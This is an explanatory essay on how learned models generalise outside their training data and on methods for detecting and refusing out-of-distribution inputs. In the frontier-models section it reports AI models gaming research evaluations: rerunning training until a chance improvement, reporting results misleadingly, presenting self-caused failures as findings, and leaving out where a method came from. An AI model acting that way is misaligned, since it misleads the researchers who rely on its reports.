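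The two results are compatible. CLIP performs well when it has trained on drawings but not on close matches to the test drawings, as one would expect if it combines familiar parts. It performs much worse when a whole style is missing from its training data. For images, broad training seems to extend the range a long way, including to many new combinations, without removing the limit. However, the largest of these experiments used 57 million pictures, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues had only the steady ratio as evidence that the result would hold for larger collections.

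### Controlled tests of language models

Language models are harder to test in this way because any subject can turn up somewhere in their large body of training text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They avoided the problem by training models from scratch on puzzles they generated themselves.

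Each puzzle applies operations to a short string of letters. One operation, rotation, moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so BIRD becomes OVEQ. The other, a shift, moves the first letter to the end, so BIRD becomes IRDB. A two-step puzzle names two operations, and the model has to write the intermediate string and the final one.

The models solved 100% of new puzzles that used combinations from their training data. Models trained on three of the four possible combinations (rotate-rotate, rotate-shift and shift-rotate) solved 0.01% of puzzles that used the fourth, shift-shift. These models always got the intermediate step right but almost always got the final answer wrong, apparently because they followed the most similar combination they had learned.

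Another test produced the reverse pattern. Models trained only on rotate-shift puzzles always got the right final answer to shift-rotate puzzles, because the order does not affect the result. But their written steps were always wrong, because they followed the order used in training. A tester who checked only the answers would have wrongly concluded that the models could carry out the steps in the new order.

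Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained only on one-step puzzles could not do two-step ones. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question lowered accuracy, and inserting them did the most harm.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning depends on similarity to the training data, and that model size makes little difference. They trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. They saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles.

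It is doubtful how far this applies to broadly trained models, because the experiments varied model size much more than breadth of training. Every training puzzle that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so the data fitted the rule "after a shift, rotate" as well as the intended rule, "do the second operation named". This is another case of underspecification. A model trained on thousands of operations in many different orders would have much better evidence for the intended rule. As in CoinRun, a little variety helped a great deal, and the models quickly learned a previously unseen combination when it made up about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples.

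The two fine-tuned models are a fairer test, since both had already learned from a lot of ordinary text. But fine-tuning on a few kinds of puzzle may have replaced a general skill with a narrower one, and both models are small by 2026 standards. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that artificial puzzles may not capture the variety of natural language.

Their theoretical argument doesn't settle the matter either. Their bound, like that of Ben-David and colleagues, adds a term for the distance between the two distributions. For entirely new inputs, that term alone is twice the largest possible loss, so the bound is consistent with every outcome, including a perfect score.

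### Frontier models in 2026

Frontier models, the most capable models, are large and broadly trained enough that the objection about size does not apply to them, but outsiders cannot control what they are trained on. They score very high on some tests meant to require more than recall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

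MindStudio, a software company, notes that OpenAI ran the ARC-AGI-3 test with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models it was compared with were tested under less favourable conditions. This makes the improvement over those models uncertain, but not the score itself. The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, called the result a real advance in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it does not prove general intelligence.

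Results on open-ended research are less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI that comes close to a controlled test of novelty. The experiment was based on a recent paper on SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and used two models that had never been exposed to it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to invent a technique that would improve a strong baseline as much as SDPO did.

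Sol's method, apparently copied from earlier ones, achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and both reported their results misleadingly.

This result doesn't show that models can't go beyond their training data, because the solution was hard to carry out as well as to think of. Fable 5 did not match SDPO's score even when Epoch gave it the text of the original paper, and newer models that had apparently memorised the paper also fell short. A failure on the task therefore doesn't show whether a model couldn't find the idea or couldn't carry it out.

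Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

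### A new problem with known methods

In the same month, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for more than 15 years. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. An example with four bits is

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Here it is 0.25 for x₄, 0.02 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃. The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v measures how much f varies and d is the degree of f, the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term.

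This matters for quantum computing because such a polynomial gives the probability that a quantum computer answers yes. An ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit and soon predict that probability for most inputs. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer.

The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

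If the training range consists of problems with known solutions, this problem was outside it, because no earlier proof existed for the model to copy. But the proof built on earlier work. PSI credits ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and four specialists who had settled a special case in August wrote that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work". Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some more years. If the training range is instead defined by methods, much of the proof may have been inside it, and the achievement was to find and extend the right combination.

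Either definition of "in range" is acceptable, but it has to be chosen before the result is known. If someone calls every success "in range" because some of the methods were known, and every failure "out of range", no experiment could contradict their theory. Counting a result as in range because some of its methods were known would also put most human mathematics in range.

The method-based reading also gets harder to defend as the results get more surprising. Later in November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. If known methods were enough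 for the proof, a leading expert had seriously underestimated them.

The proofs and Epoch's results seem to conflict, but they measure different things. A system that searches for a proof can discard every attempt that the checker rejects. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 independent attempts fail. The chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A proof checked in Lean therefore shows that a system can reach a result, but gives little evidence of how often its unchecked answers would be right. In-range generalisation concerns that error rate, and so do Epoch's tests, which judge each piece of work with its mistakes included. Epoch's SDPO task did have a numerical score, but a lucky training run could raise it, whereas Lean rejects a false proof however it was produced.

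The systems also differed. PSI used an unreleased model and its own research software, while Epoch tested publicly available models. The proofs are strong evidence that broadly trained models can solve previously unsolved problems, but they don't show that the same models are reliable on unfamiliar inputs when nothing checks their answers.

### When the training data are unknown

All these arguments depend on knowing what a model learned from. OpenAI has not released the pictures it used to train CLIP, which is one reason studies of CLIP use LAION instead. Companies also generally keep the training data of frontier models secret. Zhao and colleagues list this among the limits of their work, since outsiders cannot measure how far a question lies from data they cannot see.

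The bound of Ben-David and colleagues has the same problem, because estimating its distance term requires inputs from both the training and deployment distributions. A customer who builds a product on someone else's model has only the deployment inputs.

Publishing the data would help only to a limited extent. LAION is open, but it is far too large for anyone to look through. With strict settings, the classifiers in the second CLIP study classified 28.4% of LAION's pictures as photographs and 7.9% as renditions, and left 63.7% undecided. With looser settings, the share of renditions rose to 13.9%. Drawings are unusually easy to define, and it would be harder to decide which pages of a web-sized collection are relevant to a tax question that contains a false assumption.

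Outsiders can partly get around this by using dates, because a model can't have learned from a paper published after its training data were collected. Epoch's SDPO test relied on this, but such tests go out of date quickly. Before Owen and Bye had finished writing up the results, companies had released models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, and its write-up did not mention where the method came from, so someone who read only the write-up could have thought the model had invented the method.

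A recent date doesn't guarantee unfamiliar content, either. A tax question written this morning may be nearly the same as thousands of older ones.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

A developer with full control of the data could test the disagreement. It would choose a subject, such as driving on ice, delete everything about it, and train a series of models on increasingly broad collections of the remaining material. It would train a second series on the same collections with the deleted material put back, then ask both series the same questions about braking on ice.

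If broad training removes the limit, the difference in accuracy between the two series should shrink towards zero as the collections become broader, because texts about friction, tyres and skating rinks would supply the missing information. If broad training only widens the range, the difference should persist. A third series could keep texts about cars and texts about ice but leave out any that mention both. This would show whether the models can combine familiar subjects, which is a weaker ability than coping with a missing one.

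The second series is essential because if even the models with full information fail, the questions are too hard. This was the case in the SDPO test, so it could not properly measure novelty. The CLIP experiment with 57 million photographs included a proper comparison of this kind, and the gap persisted, but its collections differed in the number of photographs, not in how many kinds of material they covered.

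Thorough deletion would be difficult because the puzzle models needed only about 15 examples in 100,000 to pick up a missing combination, and a filter that is right 98% of the time could easily let through more than that. The experiment would also take many large training runs, which few companies could afford.

A cheaper version would use existing models. Outside researchers would write the test questions and keep them secret until the model's training had finished. The developer would then search its training data for the closest matches to each question and publish the model's score along with how close the matches were. This would show whether accuracy falls as the matches become more distant, as it did for CLIP on sketches, without requiring the developer to release its data.

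## Detecting and refusing inputs outside the training range

Ordinary software refuses invalid inputs, so perhaps a component with a learned model could refuse unfamiliar ones. For the stopping-distance component, this takes one line of code. The engineer knows that the braking runs cover 5 to 30 m/s and can make the component report a fault at any other speed, so that the check that rejects −4 m/s also rejects 60 m/s.

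A validity check applies a written limit, so anyone can work out whether its result is correct. Nobody can write such a limit for photographs or text, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has to estimate where the training range ends. Engineers usually build the detector from in-range examples alone, because they don't know what other inputs will turn up. It can miss an OOD input or wrongly flag a familiar one.

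Most detectors reduce an input to a single score and compare it with a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of in-range test examples pass and the other 5% are false alarms. A stricter threshold catches more out-of-range inputs but also raises more false alarms.

### Confidence in the output

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, and the detector refuses any input that scores below the threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this old method still competes with the best newer ones.

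A detector that refuses inputs when the network's confidence is low would refuse the wrong ones for the dashboard light. The network is least confident near 26.2 m/s, where the light should come on. A confidence threshold of 58% would refuse about 5% of the training speeds, all between 25.6 and 26.8 m/s, where the engineer has plenty of runs. The detector would accept a reading of 60 m/s, which is outside the training range, because the network is almost certain at that speed.

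Low confidence means that the network scores no known class far above the others, which can also happen with familiar inputs, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated these photographs from pictures of unknown classes with an AUC of only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. In their tests of 14 image networks, detectors with thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of out-of-distribution pictures. With a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the detectors accepted over 92% of the sentence pairs from two other collections, which is little better than accepting 95% of all inputs at random.

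### Distance between features

A second type of detector compares features, the numbers that describe a picture in the network's last hidden layer. The engineer runs the training pictures through the network and calculates the average features of each class, μ_c. The engineer also calculates the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new picture x with features e(x), the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

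score = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The matrix gives less weight to deviations in features that normally vary a lot. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a picture 5 units from the average in the first has a score of 25, but a picture 5 units from the average in the second has a score of 0.25.

The method works well if speed itself is the only feature. The training speeds average 17.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 7.2 m/s. Every training run is within 1.7 standard deviations of the average, whereas 60 m/s is 5.9 away. But the detector would accept 20 m/s on ice, because that speed is close to the average and the road surface isn't a feature.

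With images, the detector depends on the features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUC of only 0.537.

Even when some features reveal the difference, the others can hide it. Li and colleagues used examples of the OOD pictures to find the most informative combinations of features, which raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of OOD inputs to expect.

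The researchers estimated the best possible result by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Even with features from the largest network they tested, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation on a difficult dataset. They call this error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

### Estimated density

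A third type of detector uses a generative model, trained without labels, that assigns a probability density to every possible picture. Training raises the density of the training pictures, and since the total probability must be 1, other pictures should get low densities. The detector refuses any picture whose density is below a threshold.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low density can fail completely. They trained a generative model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits for each of the 3,072 values in a picture, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits and SVHN pictures 2.39. Over a whole picture, this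 makes the density of a typical SVHN picture about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high. The same thing happened when they trained on pictures of clothes and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model.

The effect did not occur when the datasets were swapped, with a model trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. This suggests that an image's simplicity affects the density it receives. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images consistently received the highest densities.

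*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains the failure in terms of entropy, the average number of bits that a perfect model of a collection would need. Any other model needs more, and the excess is a penalty for mismatch. A Glow model trained on house numbers needs 2.06 bits for new ones, so the penalty for the model trained on CIFAR-10 is roughly 0.33 bits. But CIFAR-10 pictures are so varied that even a model trained on them needs 3.46 bits. This difference in complexity hides the penalty for unfamiliar house numbers. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* reports that correcting the score for complexity makes detection much better.

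Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that models like Glow mainly learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are not specific to the objects in the training pictures.

It is still odd that these models never generate house numbers, despite giving them such high densities. One explanation is that the densest inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it, because nearly every actual sequence has about 600 heads. On this view, a detector should also refuse inputs with unusually high density.

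In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can assign high density to inputs outside the training range yet rarely generate them. Suppose a model of speeds spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly between 5 and 30 m/s, the training range, and puts the other 0.1% in a band 0.001 m/s wide at 60 m/s. The density is 0.04 per m/s in the training range and 1 per m/s in the band, 25 times as high, but only one generated speed in a thousand falls in the band. Simple pictures can occupy such thin regions because they vary in fewer directions than complex ones. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the number of directions in which the data can vary around each input, and refuse the input if either that number or the density is low. Their detector matched or beat others that used the same generative models.

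In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the argument from typical inputs because it implies that someone who kept collecting CIFAR-10 pictures would eventually get a house number, which is hard to believe. They think the true density of house numbers is zero and the high densities the model gives them are errors. If so, a perfect model would detect every house number.

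Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, seem to contradict this. They show that density depends on how the inputs are recorded, as it did when the engineer recorded the square of the speed. Under mild conditions, a reversible change of units can make all densities equal, so that no density threshold can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. But their proof assumes that the density is above zero everywhere, and a density of zero stays zero in any units. Both results can therefore be right, and the disagreement is about whether familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap. According to *Resultant* (2024), the basic reasons for the failure were still unresolved. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a move away from density towards tests on the model's internal description of an input.

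### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures what an engineer wants to know, which is whether an input came from outside the training range. Deciding that requires knowing how common the input is outside the range as well as within it.

One of their examples is a measurement that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in the training range and on 2 elsewhere. A detector that uses the exact training density scores values as more suspicious the further they are from 0 in either direction, and has an AUC of 0.86. A detector that scores higher values as more suspicious reaches 0.92, although it doesn't use the shape of the training distribution. But choosing the second detector requires knowing where the foreign values lie.

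Several popular remedies have the same weakness. One adds an "anything else" class and trains the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Another remedy trains the network to give low-confidence answers for a large collection of outside pictures. This improved detection on most of their tests but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10 percentage points. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but they improved slowly on the difficult collections.

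An engineer might care less about where an input came from than about whether the answer is right. If a photograph shows both a dog and a bicycle, a classifier that must name one object may reasonably decline to answer, even though the photograph is in range. An X-ray model that works on images from a new hospital should not refuse them for being new. Li and colleagues accept that new inputs should not be refused when the model works on them, and advise engineers to decide first whether they want a model to handle a change or report it. A confidence score can be useful for predicting errors but poor at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

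### One alarm in six

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| In range | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, or about one in six. To make half of them correct, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% without missing more OOD inputs. In Li and colleagues' image tests, the detectors caught fewer than 40% of OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. If a detector caught 40%, about one alarm in 13 would be correct, and it would miss 60 of the 100 OOD inputs.

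OOD inputs make up 1% of arriving inputs but only 0.05% of those the detector passes to the model. Whether this is worth 495 unnecessary refusals depends on the consequences of a refusal. A radiologist can look at 590 extra scans, but a driver can't deal with a component that takes ten readings a second and refuses more than 2,000 of them an hour. The engineer could make the component refuse only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce their rate to about 1 in 8,000, but consecutive readings are usually alike, so the real improvement would be smaller.

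### When detection can be learned

Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector beats guessing against every possible foreign distribution, so a better detector could not eliminate all such failures. Suppose a detector scores each speed by its distance from 17.5 m/s. If a customer's speeds are spread evenly between 17.5 and 30 m/s, their scores have the same distribution as those from the training runs. This failure is harmless because all those speeds are in range, but the theorem also covers harmful ones.

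In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when more training data would bring a detector as close as desired to the best one available. The detector learns only from in-range examples but must work on every out-of-range distribution under consideration.

A detector can't learn the best rule for accepting or refusing inputs from the training data alone if the familiar and foreign distributions may overlap. For example, if speeds in foreign runs range from 20 to 60 m/s, a reading of 25 m/s could come from either a familiar or a foreign run. The detector should accept the reading in the first case and refuse it in the second, but it can't tell which case applies. The right balance depends on how common foreign runs are, which can't be determined from the training data.

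Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable in general if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, as families of neural networks normally do, and can accept infinitely many inputs. After any number of braking runs, small gaps remain between the recorded speeds, and the foreign speeds could all lie in one of them.

Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection can be learned, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of detectors is rich enough. If the number of possible training distributions is finite, detection can be learned if and only if, for each training distribution, a single detector can come close to the best possible performance both on it and on every foreign distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that engineers should design detectors for particular situations instead of expecting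 one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. They show that a detector can fail even when the familiar and foreign distributions are separate and the amount of data it needs is allowed to vary from case to case. But they also show that detection is possible if every foreign input is guaranteed to be more than a distance τ from every point in the training range. A detector can then accept exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. It will never accept a foreign input, and it will refuse fewer familiar ones as the data grow.

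If τ is 1 m/s and speeds are spread evenly from 5 to 30 m/s, 200 braking runs give a better than 99% chance that the detector accepts every speed in the range. Photographs would require far too many examples, for the same reason that Xu and Mannor's cells became too numerous. The engineer also has to know the gap in advance and can't learn it from the training data.

### Refusing with the help of unlabelled inputs

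The engineer can do more with a batch of inputs from actual use, even if nobody has labelled them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, assume that such a batch is available, that the correct answer to each input is the same in training and in use, and that the true rule belongs to a known family with finite VC dimension. They assume nothing about where the new inputs come from, and in one version an adversary chooses them.

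One algorithm first fits a model to the training data. It then looks for another model in the same family that agrees with the first on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees on many of the new ones. The algorithm refuses the new inputs on which the two models disagree, because the training data don't determine the right answer there. It repeats the search until it finds no more such models.

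In the dashboard light example, which inputs the algorithm refuses depends on the family of rules it considers. If the family contains only thresholds, every rule that fits the braking runs turns the light on at 60 m/s, so the algorithm accepts that speed and is right on a dry road. If the family instead contains intervals, the light could go off again at some higher speed. Rules that fit the runs equally well then disagree at 60 m/s, so the algorithm refuses that input. It refuses because the answer is uncertain, whereas a detector refuses because the input is unfamiliar.

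With enough examples, the algorithm guarantees with high probability that

(share of training-type inputs refused) + (share of new inputs accepted and answered wrongly) ≤ ε

The guarantee does not limit how many of the new inputs the algorithm refuses. On a test track with speeds from 40 to 60 m/s, the algorithm with intervals could refuse every input and still satisfy the guarantee. No better guarantee is possible in general, because the training data sometimes contain no information about the new inputs.

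The unlabelled batch is essential. Suppose the nearest recorded runs leave the threshold uncertain by 0.02 m/s, and the model is wrong at 26.205 m/s. The error hardly matters in ordinary driving, but a customer might set the cruise control to exactly that speed. Each reading at that speed looks normal on its own, so the problem shows up only when many of them, say a thousand, form a suspicious cluster. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2023) describes the need for test inputs and for abstention as the drawback of this guarantee. A car that must respond within a tenth of a second can't wait for a batch, though its maker could review the day's readings overnight.

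Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version of the approach on handwriting. They trained it on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals. Most of the letters it refused were capitals. They warn that refusals can be unfair. For example, a face-recognition system trained mostly on people with light skin might refuse people with dark skin much more often. They recommend collecting better data in such cases. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to systems that learn to act by imitation.

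### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Goldwasser and colleagues' method relies on finding the best-fitting rule in a family, and for some simple families no known method does that quickly. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) presents algorithms that are faster because they accept or reject the whole batch at once. If the algorithm accepts, then with high probability the model's error on the new distribution is at most ε. If the new distribution is the same as the training distribution, the algorithm must accept with high probability.

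One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of powers and products of the inputs. In the stopping-distance model, the true distance is a quadratic function of speed. Suppose the fitted curve is also quadratic. The squared error then contains no power of speed above the fourth, so its average depends only on the averages of v, v², v³ and v⁴. If these are the same in training and in use, the average squared error is also the same, even if the two distributions differ in other ways. The algorithm therefore rejects the batch if any of these averages has changed noticeably.

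To apply this to yes-or-no rules, Klivans and colleagues enclose each rule between two polynomials that are close together on average. They assume nothing about the new inputs, but the training inputs must follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a normal one. The number of averages also grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million with 100 input variables and powers up to the fourth.

The correct answers must also have stayed the same. If they have changed, the limit on the error grows with λ, as in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The table compares the three methods on the dashboard light, using intervals for Goldwasser and colleagues' method.

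| New inputs | Gap detector, τ = 1 m/s | Goldwasser and colleagues | Moment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre, 5 to 10 m/s | Accepts, correctly | Accepts, correctly | Rejects unnecessarily |
| Dry test track, 40 to 60 m/s | Refuses | Refuses | Rejects |
| Ice, same speeds as in training | Accepts, 65% wrong | Accepts, 65% wrong | Accepts, 65% wrong |

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that judging a whole batch of inputs is no easier than judging each one, if the training distribution can be anything. They do this by converting any efficient method for batches into an efficient method for single inputs. The batch method rejects when it detects a difference between the training inputs and the new ones. The conversion uses such differences to divide the input space into regions, then refuses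 inputs in the regions that contain almost only new inputs.

Known obstacles to judging single inputs therefore also apply to batches. Even for rules that only compare a weighted sum with a threshold, an efficient method would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. One way round this is to make assumptions about the training distribution. Another is to let the algorithm request the correct answers for inputs of its choice before it sees the new batch, much as an engineer might order extra braking runs at chosen speeds. Klivans and colleagues show that this is enough for these threshold rules.

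### Fallbacks and limits around the model

Refusing an input makes a system safer only if something else can take over. Ariane 5 was lost because both inertial units shut down and nothing replaced them. If the stopping-distance component rejects an input, the car could blank the display and alert the driver, or use a conservative estimate from a hand-written formula.

With a suitable fallback, the system can do much better than its model. In an earlier example, a tenth of a customer's driving was above 30 m/s, where the model was always wrong, and the overall error rate was 10.9%. A detector that catches 95% of the readings above 30 m/s and raises false alarms on 5% of the others would reduce wrong predictions to about 1.4% of all readings, and the component would refuse 14%. Most of the remaining errors would come from inside the training range, where the engineer has measured the error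 rate.

The component can also check the model's output against hand-written limits. Ordinary tyres are unlikely to grip with a μ above 1, so it could reject any distance shorter than v²/(2g). At 20 m/s, the limit is 20.4 m, which would catch the model that predicts 0 m in narrow bands of speed. At 60 m/s, the limit is 184 m, so the component would accept the 197 m predicted by the network that continues in a straight line, although the car needs 262 m to stop. The component therefore also needs the range check on speed.

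A second speed sensor would not help at 60 m/s, because both sensors would correctly report the same speed. A different kind of sensor can measure conditions that the model's input leaves out. The car could use a thermometer to switch the display off near freezing. It could also measure how fast it slows when the driver brakes hard. On ice, it would lose only about 1 m/s every second, instead of 6.9 m/s. This would detect the change in the road that all three methods in the table missed, but only after the driver starts braking.

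The European space industry recommends a similar arrangement in ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which gives guidelines for using learned models inside a "safety cage". Other processes run alongside the model, and the designers define warning states and catastrophic states. ECSS treats a learned function as one part of a system that may also contain hand-written code. It expects learned functions to respond well to behaviour missing from the training data, but only within the training domain. The handbook does not cover the most critical category of software.

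The code around the model needs testing too, and the methods Ballista used to test operating systems also apply to it. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison et al., 2018) describes ASTAA, a tool that automatically stress-tests robots and other autonomous systems. Over five years, the team used it on 17 systems, robots and software libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Like Ballista's tests, these can expose crashes, hangs and broken safety rules, but not a distance estimate that is plausible but wrong.

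If the finished car passes such tests and is driven at 60 m/s on the test track, its range check rejects the reading. The display goes blank and the driver sees a warning that gives the reason, while the brakes work as usual. The car as a whole degrades gracefully, although its model would still have predicted 197 m.
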